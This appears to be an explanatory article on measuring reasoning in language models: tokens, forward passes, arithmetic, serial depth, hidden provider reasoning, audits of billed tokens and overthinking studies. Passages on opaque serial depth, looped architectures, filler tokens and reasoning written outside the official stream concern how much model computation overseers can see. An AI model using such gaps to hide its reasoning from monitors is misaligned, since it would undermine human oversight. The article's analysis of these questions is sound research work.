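# Visible reasoning steps and internal computation in language models

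## What is being counted when we count a model's reasoning steps?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes which token is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The strongest current models write out their working at length before they answer. Outsiders who want to know how much a model computed usually count things such as paragraphs of this working, billed tokens or actions taken. These counts differ from one another and from the amount of computation inside the network, often by large factors.

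### How a model produces text

A separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. SK Telecom's model has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Other developers use other vocabularies, so the same passage yields different counts in different models. For this reason, Roberts, Han and Albanie warn against treating tokens as a stable unit in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026). In *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the highest count for identical text was 1.22 times the lowest in English and more than five times the lowest in Tamil and Khmer.

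Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. Each token enters the bottom of the stack as a long list of numbers. A layer brings in information from earlier tokens (attention), transforms the list further, and passes the result to the layer above. The network does this using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers fixed during training. The numbers it computes as it runs are its activations. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. At the top, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software uses these probabilities to pick one.

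The software then adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k new tokens, M is the network, and ⊕ adds the next token to the end. Only the text has to carry over from one run to the next. Servers also store intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache, but this only saves time, since the network would recompute the same values from the tokens alone. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. Such a person might do several sums mentally and write down only the last result, so the whiteboard would not show the whole calculation.

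A language model can do only a limited amount of sequential work in a single pass, so writing out intermediate steps helps. The text it writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. Early users had to ask for one, with prompts such as "let's think step by step". Developers now use reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, to produce reasoning models that write a long chain of thought unprompted. The chain is ordinary text. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* shows how it is separated from the final answer in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model emits a special marker token, and a parser routes the text that follows into a separate stream.

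Most providers also let the user choose a reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model reason more or less about a request. OpenAI's documentation lists values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. In gpt-oss, the setting is a line in the instructions before the user's request, which the model is trained to follow. The training differs between developers. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that overran a token budget, while Qwen3 enforces its budget by interrupting the reasoning as it runs. "High" effort is therefore not a standard amount of reasoning across models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance" and points users who need a firm ceiling to a separate token limit.

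### Six quantities

A realistic example is a model with 60 layers and 30 billion active parameters that writes 1,000 reasoning tokens and then answers. The model card for *Kimi K2.6*, an open-weight model, lists 61 layers and 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion. A.X K2 also has 61 layers and activates 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters. Both models are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only a small share of the weights, called the active parameters.

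People use a model's "steps" or "thinking" loosely to mean at least six things: the steps a reader can pick out in the text, the billed reasoning tokens, the forward passes, the arithmetic operations, the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, and the agent turns.

The number of reasoning steps in a text depends on how the reader divides it. *TRACES* (2026) lists methods that divide text at tokens, sentences, paragraphs or points chosen by a second model, and finds no consensus among researchers on what a reasoning step is. On a sample of 100 chains, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) counted an average of 111.7 units per chain when dividing by paragraph and 182.3 when dividing by sentence. If the 1,000 tokens of the worked example fell into 20 paragraphs, the same ratio would give about 33 steps when dividing by sentence.

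The count of billed reasoning tokens is firmer, because the provider's software records it. OpenAI says a request typically uses a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, and charges for them as output even though the user cannot read them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounted for a median 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens in runs with reasoning switched on. But the billed total may cover more than one continuous chain. OpenAI's "pro" mode adds up all the model work behind an answer and charges for the total, so a bill for 10,000 tokens could in principle cover one long chain or ten separate attempts of 1,000 each.

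In the simplest setup each token takes one forward pass, so the example needs 1,000 of them. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) says that most major providers probably do this, and estimates that it makes writing about three times faster. On that estimate, the main model could produce the 1,000 tokens in a few hundred passes. The amount of arithmetic does not fall with the number of passes, because the main model still has to process every proposed token, including the ones the software discards.

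The usual estimate of the arithmetic is two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For the example:

2 × 30 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹³ operations.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces this approximation to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and notes that it omits the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. If the example model has 64 attention units per layer, each working with keys and values of 128 numbers, Epoch AI's formula gives about 2 million extra operations for every earlier token. With a short prompt, each of the 1,000 tokens has on average a little over 500 tokens before it, which adds around 2% to the total. At 30,000 tokens of context, the extra operations equal those done with the weights. Some newer designs cap this extra work. A.X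 K2, for example, attends to only 2,048 selected positions however long the text is.

The number of operations is also distinct from the cost of running them. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model on one graphics card, the relative cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the number of requests sharing the card rises from 1 to 70.

The longest chain of dependent operations is harder to see from outside, and it matters more for what a model can work out. A thousand clerks can add a thousand pairs of numbers at once, but nobody can do the second line of a long division before the first. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a transformer does a vast amount of parallel work in each pass but little serial work. In the example, each of the 60 layers has to wait for the one before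 it, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. Each token therefore allows 60 layers in sequence, and the whole chain of thought allows up to 60,000. The architecture sets that maximum, but the run of dependent work would be much shorter if later tokens made no use of earlier ones.

Layers are a rough unit for this purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation operation should count as a separate layer. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) call "layer" an informal definition. Both papers count elementary operations instead.

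When a model acts through tools, for example by running code or clicking on a screen, its steps can also be counted as agent turns, but the definition of a turn varies. Anthropic treats a whole sequence of tool calls and results as one assistant turn, whereas many benchmarks count every action. The amount of reasoning behind each action also varies widely. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, ten models averaged between 10.6 and 19.7 steps per round, while their reasoning tokens per step ranged from 50 to 448. Raising the effort setting does not always increase turns along with tokens. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort produced more output tokens in nearly the same number of turns on the agent benchmark τ²-bench, but increased both tokens and turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

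### Three changes to the example

Suppose first that the provider shows the user a 100-token summary of the reasoning. The reader now finds perhaps two or three steps instead of 20. Nothing else changes, apart from the little extra computation needed to write the summary. Anthropic and Google both charge for the full reasoning even when they return only a summary. Someone who estimated the arithmetic from the visible text would get 6 × 10¹² operations, a tenth of the true figure.

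Suppose the network runs every layer twice before it produces a token. Engineers call this design a looped transformer, and Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a press report that OpenAI used it in GPT-6 Astra. The text and the bill stay the same, but the arithmetic doubles to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Each token now allows 120 layers of computation in sequence, about the same as in an ordinary 120-layer model. Both runs use the same 30 billion weights, so the parameter count doesn't change, and the standard formula gives only half the actual number of operations.

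The third change replaces 500 of the 1,000 tokens with a fixed row of dots. The bill and the amount of arithmetic stay the same, but a reader finds about half as many steps. The longest dependent chain also shortens. Because the dots are fixed in advance, they carry no result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and only the other 500 tokens can link one pass to the next. That leaves at most 30,000 layers in sequence. The passes over the dots may still have contributed something, since later tokens can draw on their activations through attention, but finding out whether they did requires an experiment rather than a count.

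| Quantity | Original run | Reader sees a 100-token summary | Every layer runs twice | Half the tokens are dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps a reader can pick out | 20 | 2 or 3 | 20 | about 10 |
| Reasoning tokens billed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forward passes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | 6 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Layers in sequence, per token | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
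| Layers in sequence, whole chain | up to 60,000 | up to 60,000 | up to 120,000 | up to 30,000 |
| Agent turns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Raw computation and computation that serves the answer

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) observes that researchers widely treat token count as a direct proxy for the computation a model uses on a request. In a standard transformer, token count is a good proxy for raw arithmetic. If the model is fixed and the context is not too long, doubling the tokens about doubles the operations. Comparisons between models need a correction for the arithmetic per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so each of its tokens takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a Kimi K2.6 token.

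The operation count doesn't measure how much of the arithmetic helped with the problem. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds the shortest opening portion of the chain from which the model already gets the correct answer, and treats the rest as redundant or harmful. By this definition, if the example model could have answered correctly after 400 tokens, 2.4 × 10¹³ operations were needed and the other 3.6 × 10¹³ were not. The provider would still have performed all of them and billed for them accurately. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* makes the same point from the buyer's side and adds that a correct result does not show the extra effort was worth paying for.

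Extra reasoning can also lower a model's success rate. In *CLASHarness*, raising Gemini 3.5 Flash from low to high effort reduced its success rate from 13.5% to 3.0%, because repetitive loops used up the 20 steps it had for each round. Of the other nine models, five improved significantly with more effort and four did not change.

Outside researchers still mostly use token counts because they have few alternatives. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calls the count "only a surface proxy" for effective reasoning effort but uses it anyway because the alternative it discusses requires the activations at each layer, which commercial providers do not expose.

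A change of architecture can also break the link between token count and raw arithmetic. If every layer runs exactly twice, an outsider who knows about the loop can double the estimate. But Sheffield and colleagues note that some designs let the length of a forward pass vary. If the example model could run its layers one to eight times per token, 1,000 tokens could take anywhere from 6 × 10¹³ to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the bill would show the same token count.

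## How much of a model's reasoning can outsiders see?

A customer of a closed model gets the answer, a count of the tokens used and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. The developer keeps the full reasoning private. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and read everything it writes.

### What each provider returns

Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return a "thinking block" when they reason before answering, according to the company's developer guide. The block contains a text field and a signature. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it was. The text field is empty by default. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original reasoning. The models can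 also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. Customers see only a summary of each note, though they pay for the full note.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reasoning summaries are optional, and some customers have to verify their organisation to get them. If OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, the response includes the reasoning in encrypted form. Google's guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, describes optional summaries and encrypted "thought signatures". Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers a second interface to the models, specifies that every reasoning step has a signature but may have an empty summary.

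| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | gpt-oss (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Never | Never | Never | Yes |
| Summary | On request | On request | On request | Not needed |
| Encrypted copy | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the conversation | Yes | None |
| Reasoning token count | Included in the output total | Separate figure | Separate figure | Anyone can count |

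According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

Outside researchers who use the public interface see the same material as any other customer. A contracted evaluator's access depends on the contract. McCanna writes in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that Anthropic provides the full reasoning text under an enterprise agreement, so some customers appear to have access that the public interface doesn't give.

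### Reasons for hiding the text, and objections

Developers hide the full reasoning mainly to stop rivals from copying the model. A competitor that collects enough reasoning text can train its own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. OpenAI lists several safeguards against this. Its servers discard earlier reasoning if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 onwards, they also discard it if the customer edits the conversation that came before it. Presumably this prevents someone from feeding the encrypted reasoning to a model that is easier to trick into repeating it. Anthropic says that summaries prevent "misuse", and several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

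Providers also have reasons to hide raw reasoning from ordinary readers. It can be long and confusing, as *What Is Reasoning* observes of open-weight models, and some of it may be unsafe to show. Anthropic encrypts passages that it withholds on safety grounds. But these reasons do not require hiding everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning except for the withheld passages, and OpenAI lets anyone read the reasoning of gpt-oss. Fear of copying explains the current policy better than concern about content does. However, hiding the reasoning does not fully prevent copying. *What Is Reasoning* cites a 2026 paper on extracting reasoning from closed models.

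The strongest complaint is that customers pay for tokens they cannot inspect, and that the company counting the tokens earns more when the count is higher. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, citing a test run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If hidden reasoning made up 60% of that cost, a 30% overstatement of the hidden tokens would be worth about $12,000. The paper doesn't show that any provider has overstated its count.

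OpenAI warns that a request may reach its token limit while the model is still reasoning, leaving the customer to pay for the reasoning without receiving any readable output. The company suggests that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Other objections are about users' control over their own work. McCanna expected to find the model's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had saved on his computer, but found a 600-character signature instead. Encryption also makes it harder to change suppliers, because a customer who moves a conversation to another model loses the earlier reasoning. The only exceptions are Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5.2, which can read each other's reasoning blocks. Customers also can't check Anthropic's claim that its summaries preserve the key ideas, because they can't see the original reasoning.

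### The same request can use very different amounts of reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let the model determine how long it reasons, and the effort setting only influences that length. Claude Fable 5.2 may skip reasoning on a simple request, in which case the response has no thinking block. If it does reason, the thinking block's text field is empty by default, however much the model wrote.

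Google's older system sets a token budget for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens, though Google warns that the model may go over or under. Newer Gemini models use named levels instead. Models that accept the lowest level, "minimal", may still reason a little about a complex task at that setting. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) announced that the company's strongest model was open to developers on 10 November, and ngrok's *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026) advertises a choice of thinking level for each request as a way to control cost. GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) describes a similar choice of low, medium and high settings in the consumer app.

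The amount of reasoning can change even if the effort setting stays the same. When a request leaves the thinking setting out, Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't think before answering, but Claude Opus 5 does, so a developer who changes only the model's name turns on hidden reasoning. Records of the effort setting can also be misleading. OpenAI lets developers raise the effort partway through a conversation, but the response still reports the original value, so a log may show "low" beside an answer produced at "high".

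Open-weight models can differ greatly in how many reasoning tokens they use on the same problem. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens on a competition problem about apples on six trees, while gpt-oss-120b used 268. Both reached the correct answer, 220, in the published sample runs. Small changes to a question can also affect the length of the reasoning. For the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle about three doors, gpt-oss-120b recalled the answer in a few lines. When Nous Research reversed the prizes, so that two doors hid cars, the model worked through the probabilities at length.

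With a closed model, the customer would see only a longer wait and a higher token count. The wait is a poor measure because it also depends on how busy the servers are.

### Checking the count from outside

The reported count of reasoning tokens can be wrong or incomplete even if nobody falsifies it. Nous Research compared the figures that different providers returned and found some of them unusable. For some Claude models, the reasoning count covered only the shortened text shown to the customer. For other models, the reasoning count exceeded the total for the whole response, which is impossible. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on total billed output tokens.

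A count of a model's reasoning is also accurate only if the model writes that reasoning in the expected place. *What Is Reasoning* reports that some older models, with thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command for the computer to run and discard. Software that counted only the official reasoning stream would have recorded no reasoning at all.

Reasoning also adds to the input charge in long conversations. Recent Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the context, so Anthropic charges for it once as output and again as input on each later turn.

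To find out how much text providers were withholding, Nous Research plotted the number of visible characters, in the reasoning and the answer together, against the number of billed tokens. If a provider returns everything, each extra token should add about three characters. The open-weight models had slopes of 3 to 3.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slope of 2.8. The Gemini models had slopes of about 1, which suggests that Google was returning roughly a third of the text. OpenAI's models and the other Claude models had slopes of about 0.3, so their visible text hardly grew as the reasoning got longer.

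This was a small study of models from mid-2025. The result for OpenAI and Claude seemed to apply only when the whole response arrived at once, since streaming produced continuous updates. The method assumes that the billed token count is correct. A slope of 2.8 could mean that Anthropic had filtered a few words, as Nous Research suggests, but a different tokenizer or a slightly inflated count would look the same. When the slope is near zero, the visible text can't be used to check the bill.

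Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the hidden count directly. Their system, PALACE, gives a small language model the question, the final answer and the length of each, and asks it to predict how many reasoning tokens came in between. They first trained this model on general questions, then used reinforcement learning to make specialised versions for mathematics, coding, medicine and general reasoning. The reward for each prediction was

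R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / |y|),

where ŷ is the predicted number of tokens and y the true number. A perfect prediction earns 1, a prediction 30% too high or too low earns 0.7, and an error of 100% or more earns nothing. A separate classifier decides which specialised version should handle each question.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true number. The version built on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, did as follows:

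| Type of question | Predictions within 33% | Average error per request | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

These estimates are too rough for checking a single bill. For questions outside the general set, about four in ten truthfully reported counts would fall outside the 33% margin. The good score on general questions is also partly due to an easy dataset. A simple network that saw only the lengths of the question and answer was right 68% of the time there, compared with 27% in mathematics. Totals are more useful because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. An auditor with many mathematics requests might notice a provider adding 30% to every count, but couldn't distinguish a 5% overcharge from the estimator's error.

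A bigger obstacle to using PALACE on a closed model is that the auditor needs examples of that model's real reasoning for training, and these have to come from the provider under audit. Wang and colleagues assume that the provider would release a sample and that someone could verify it. Their experiments used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, where the true lengths were available. Lengths would probably be harder to predict for a model that adapts how long it reasons, or that a provider updates often, since the same question and answer could go with several true lengths.

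Another scheme, CoIn, requires the provider to take part in every audit. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the provider computes a digital fingerprint for each piece of hidden reasoning and combines the fingerprints into a tree. This commits the provider to one version of the text, and an auditor can then ask the provider to prove facts about selected pieces. CoIn can detect a false token count or meaningless padding, but it misses padding made of repeated reasoning and is less sensitive when the inflation is small. Wang and colleagues also object that the provider controls the whole process and could choose what to expose, though they have an interest in the comparison because CoIn is one of the baselines for PALACE.

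Researchers have also worked on detecting whether a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. Methods include statistical tests on the answers, comparisons of benchmark scores, and secure hardware that can certify which program ran. Tests on the answers are meant to identify which model the customer got, but they don't measure how many tokens it wrote before answering.

### Which of the six quantities an outsider can know

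Customers of a closed model can count agent turns themselves if their own software carries out the tool calls and they settle on a definition of a turn. They have to rely on the provider for the number of billed reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google report separately. For Claude, a customer can subtract the length of the answer from the output total. If the total is 1,200 tokens and the answer has 200, the other 1,000 were reasoning and any progress notes.

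Readers cannot see the steps in the original text, and there is no fixed ratio for estimating their number from the steps in a summary. In the Nous Research comparison, the visible text grew with the hidden reasoning for some providers but barely grew for others.

If the token count is accurate, it sets an upper limit on the number of forward passes used to generate those tokens, though speculative decoding can make the true number much lower. Estimating computation from the token count also requires the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish. Without it, token counts allow only rough comparisons between requests to the same model.

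The length of the longest chain of dependent operations is the hardest quantity for outsiders to determine. They would need to know how many layers the model has, whether it runs any of them more than once, and whether the billed tokens formed one chain or several parallel attempts. Even the full reasoning text would reveal only the last of these.

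## Does a longer chain of thought mean more computation on the problem?

A longer chain of thought from the same model means more arithmetic, provided the token count is accurate. People often also infer that the problem was hard or that the model did more useful work on it. To test whether harder problems produce longer chains, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model.

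### Mazes with a known amount of work

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a transformer to find paths across a 30 × 30 grid and measured each maze's difficulty with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest sum of the steps needed to reach it and the estimated steps remaining, then adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The researchers logged every addition and removal, and used the total number of these operations as the measure of difficulty. In one published example, with no walls in the way and the goal four moves from the start, A* needs 25 operations. Each takes five tokens to write, so a perfect trace of the search would be 125 tokens long.

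The model was a cut-down version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. It started from random weights, so it had learned nothing from ordinary text. Its training data paired each of 500,000 mazes with its A* trace and a shortest path. The mazes were made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The model gave a valid path for 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and the length of its traces roughly followed the length of the true A* traces.

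This match disappeared on grids with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops. On 100 grids with no obstacles, the model found a valid path in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends much more on how closely a problem resembles the training data than on how much computation it needs.

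The experiment shows that a correlation between length and difficulty on familiar problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models, which are far larger and learn through reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The result for empty grids comes from a model that failed 95 times out of 100, so it mostly shows what this model writes when it fails to solve a problem.

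### Problems that take people longer

Large reasoning models tend to write more about problems that take people longer to solve. MIT News describes a study by de Varda and colleagues (2025) in which the kinds of problems that required the most processing from reasoning models were also the ones that took people longest.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared people's response times with the token counts of seven reasoning models on 160 short questions that ask which of two explanations better fits a pair of events. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 after adjusting for question length, accounting for about 5% to 30% of the variation between questions. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step, which was not statistically significantly different from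 that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

A correlation across problems is also little guide to any one attempt. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from visual puzzles and found that, on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models, not between repeated attempts by the same model. Still, it suggests that an unusually long chain is often a sign that the attempt is going wrong.

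The correlation between token counts and human response times also holds when the amount a model writes changes greatly. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two gpt-oss models at three effort levels and found that the setting did not alter the correlation. Token counts can therefore help rank problems by difficulty for one model at one setting, but they don't show how many tokens any of the problems required.

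Training can stop a model from writing more on harder problems. In *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on items that took people longer. Versions of Qwen3-VL-8B trained for the task wrote about the same amount regardless of difficulty, although the training had made them more accurate.

### What longer chains contain

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, Kimi K2's average chain grew from 10,602 to 61,307 tokens while its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 1.0%. GPT-5 used the fewest tokens at every level and was the most accurate.

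The researchers demonstrated their method of comparing the chains' content on open-weight models solving Tents, a puzzle about placing tents on a grid. They used other language models to break each chain into single claims about the puzzle and to draw an arrow from each claim to any later claim that relied on it.

They then calculated how concentrated the reasoning was. Imagine someone who starts at a claim that rests on no earlier claim and follows the arrows at random until they run out. Some claims will receive more visits than others. The entropy of the visits, H, is high if they are spread evenly over many claims and low if they fall on a few. The efficiency of the chain is

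η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|),

where |V| is the number of claims in the chain and |C*| is the number needed to state the solution. Suppose a chain makes 100 claims and the solution takes 10. Visits spread evenly over all 100 claims give an efficiency of 0, and visits spread evenly over only 10 of them give 1.

The correlation between efficiency and token count was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, so longer chains were no more or less focused than shorter ones. They did contain proportionally more checking, as the ratio of verification claims to claims supporting the solution rose with token count (r = 0.53).

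Checking is also computation on the problem, and it can catch mistakes, so this doesn't show that the extra tokens were wasted. The efficiency score rewards concentration and would penalise a model for exploring a dead end it could not have recognised in advance. The extraction is also imperfect: the researchers inspected 200 inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct. However, efficiency scores barely changed when they used a different model to extract the claims.

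### How much of the chain the answer needs

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues without helping or that makes the answer worse. They usually measure it, as in *Thinking Past the Answer*, by finding how early in a chain the model can answer correctly if forced to stop.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the share of reasoning steps that came after the model could already answer correctly. They tested four models on two sets of mathematics problems, using only chains that had ended in a correct answer. The share ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half the chains. The share was lower on harder problems, but it was still between 46% and 85% at the hardest level.

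A model that needs only the first step of its chain might have solved the problem without writing anything. This measure therefore shows how much text the model needed, not how much computation the problem took. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial chains to GPT-4o mini, the redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%, so the reasoning models were apparently supplying part of the solution themselves when forced to stop.

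A single forced answer may also be a lucky guess. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced this problem by collecting 16 answers at every stopping point. Across six models, an average of 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 percentage points below the peak. Even for one model on one question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two chains.

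The 9-point drop probably overstates the harm. If a model's true accuracy at some point is 50%, the score from 16 answers will typically be off by about 12 points, and choosing the highest score along a chain tends to pick points where the model scored high by chance. The drop was largest, at 17 points, on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing works fairly well. On the mathematics set MATH-500 it was under 2 points, even though 79% of the tokens came after the peak. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead used the point where the model reached its final answer as the cut-off, and found that 41% to 52% of tokens came later.

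Longer reasoning also appears to hurt performance on some tasks. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories about what one character believes another believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens. However, they also limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English text, so the limit may have caused some of these failures by cutting answers off.

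### Predictions that change in the late layers

*Think Deep, Not Just Long*, introduced earlier for its criticism of token counts, proposes a measure based on the network's internal activations. The measure relies on converting the activations after any layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. This prediction settles early for some tokens but keeps changing until near the final layer for others.

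For each token, the method compares the prediction at every layer with the final layer's prediction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and larger the more they differ. A token is a "deep-thinking token" if the first layer with a divergence of 0.5 or less is at least 85% of the way up, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer gpt-oss-120b. The deep-thinking ratio is the number of these tokens divided by the total. Predictions of common words such as "and" tend to settle in early layers, while predictions of results after an equals sign tend to settle in late ones.

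The researchers sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions. For each combination of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the groups with accuracy. The average correlation was −0.594 for token count and 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio. Treating shorter chains as better would give an average correlation of 0.594, so the deep-thinking ratio is a modest improvement over that rule. Correlations between group averages tend to look stronger than those between individual responses.

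Token count correlated positively with accuracy in three of the 32 combinations, all with gpt-oss-120b at low effort. This fits the idea that a model that reasons very little gains from reasoning more. The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in two combinations.

In a more practical test, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* compared attempts at the same question. It took 48 attempts per question by gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, kept half of them, and chose the answer by a vote among that half. Keeping the shortest half beat keeping the longest half by only 0.1 to 4 percentage points across the four sets, so much of the strong negative correlation between length and accuracy may arise because hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers. Keeping the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio, estimated from only the first 50 tokens, beat keeping the shortest half by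 1.4 to 7.4 points.

But a longer attempt can have a lower ratio and still contain more deep-thinking tokens. In one published pair of attempts at a geometry problem, the wrong attempt used 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, and the correct one used 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong attempt therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, over five times the roughly 710 in the correct one. Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b lowered the ratio but improved accuracy, and the researchers warn that ratios may not be comparable between models or settings. Every token also passes through every layer, whether its prediction settles early or late, so a low ratio does not mean less arithmetic.

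### Problems with a minimum length

For some problems, there is a mathematical reason to expect longer chains. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. If the text is split in two at any point, a BAPO producing the next token can use only two things from the first part: a summary of at most *a* bits, written without access to the second part, and up to *b* individual tokens that it looks up. The theorems assume that *a* and *b* stay fixed as the input grows.

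The difficulty is clearest when the task is to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. A three-bit summary has only eight possible values, so among nine first parts of equal length with different numbers of 1s, at least two must share a summary. There is a second part for which the correct answer is "yes" after one of them and "no" after the other, but the BAPO receives the same information in both cases and so must get one wrong. The full proof arranges the strings so that the tokens the BAPO looks up are also the same.

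Writing out intermediate results gets around the limit, because each new token can carry a partial count forward. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input for this problem and two others. They also give methods that show how many tokens are enough:

| Problem | Tokens needed grow at least as fast as | Known method uses on the order of |
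|---|---|---|
| Does a string of n bits have more 1s than 0s? | n | n log n |
| Do two of n numbers add up to a target (in clock arithmetic)? | n | n |
| Is there a path between two points in a network of n points and m links? | m | n² |
| Where do you end up after following k pointers through a list of n? | not stated | k |

A long input does not always require a long chain. In the pointer problem, if k is 10, ten tokens are enough however long the list is.

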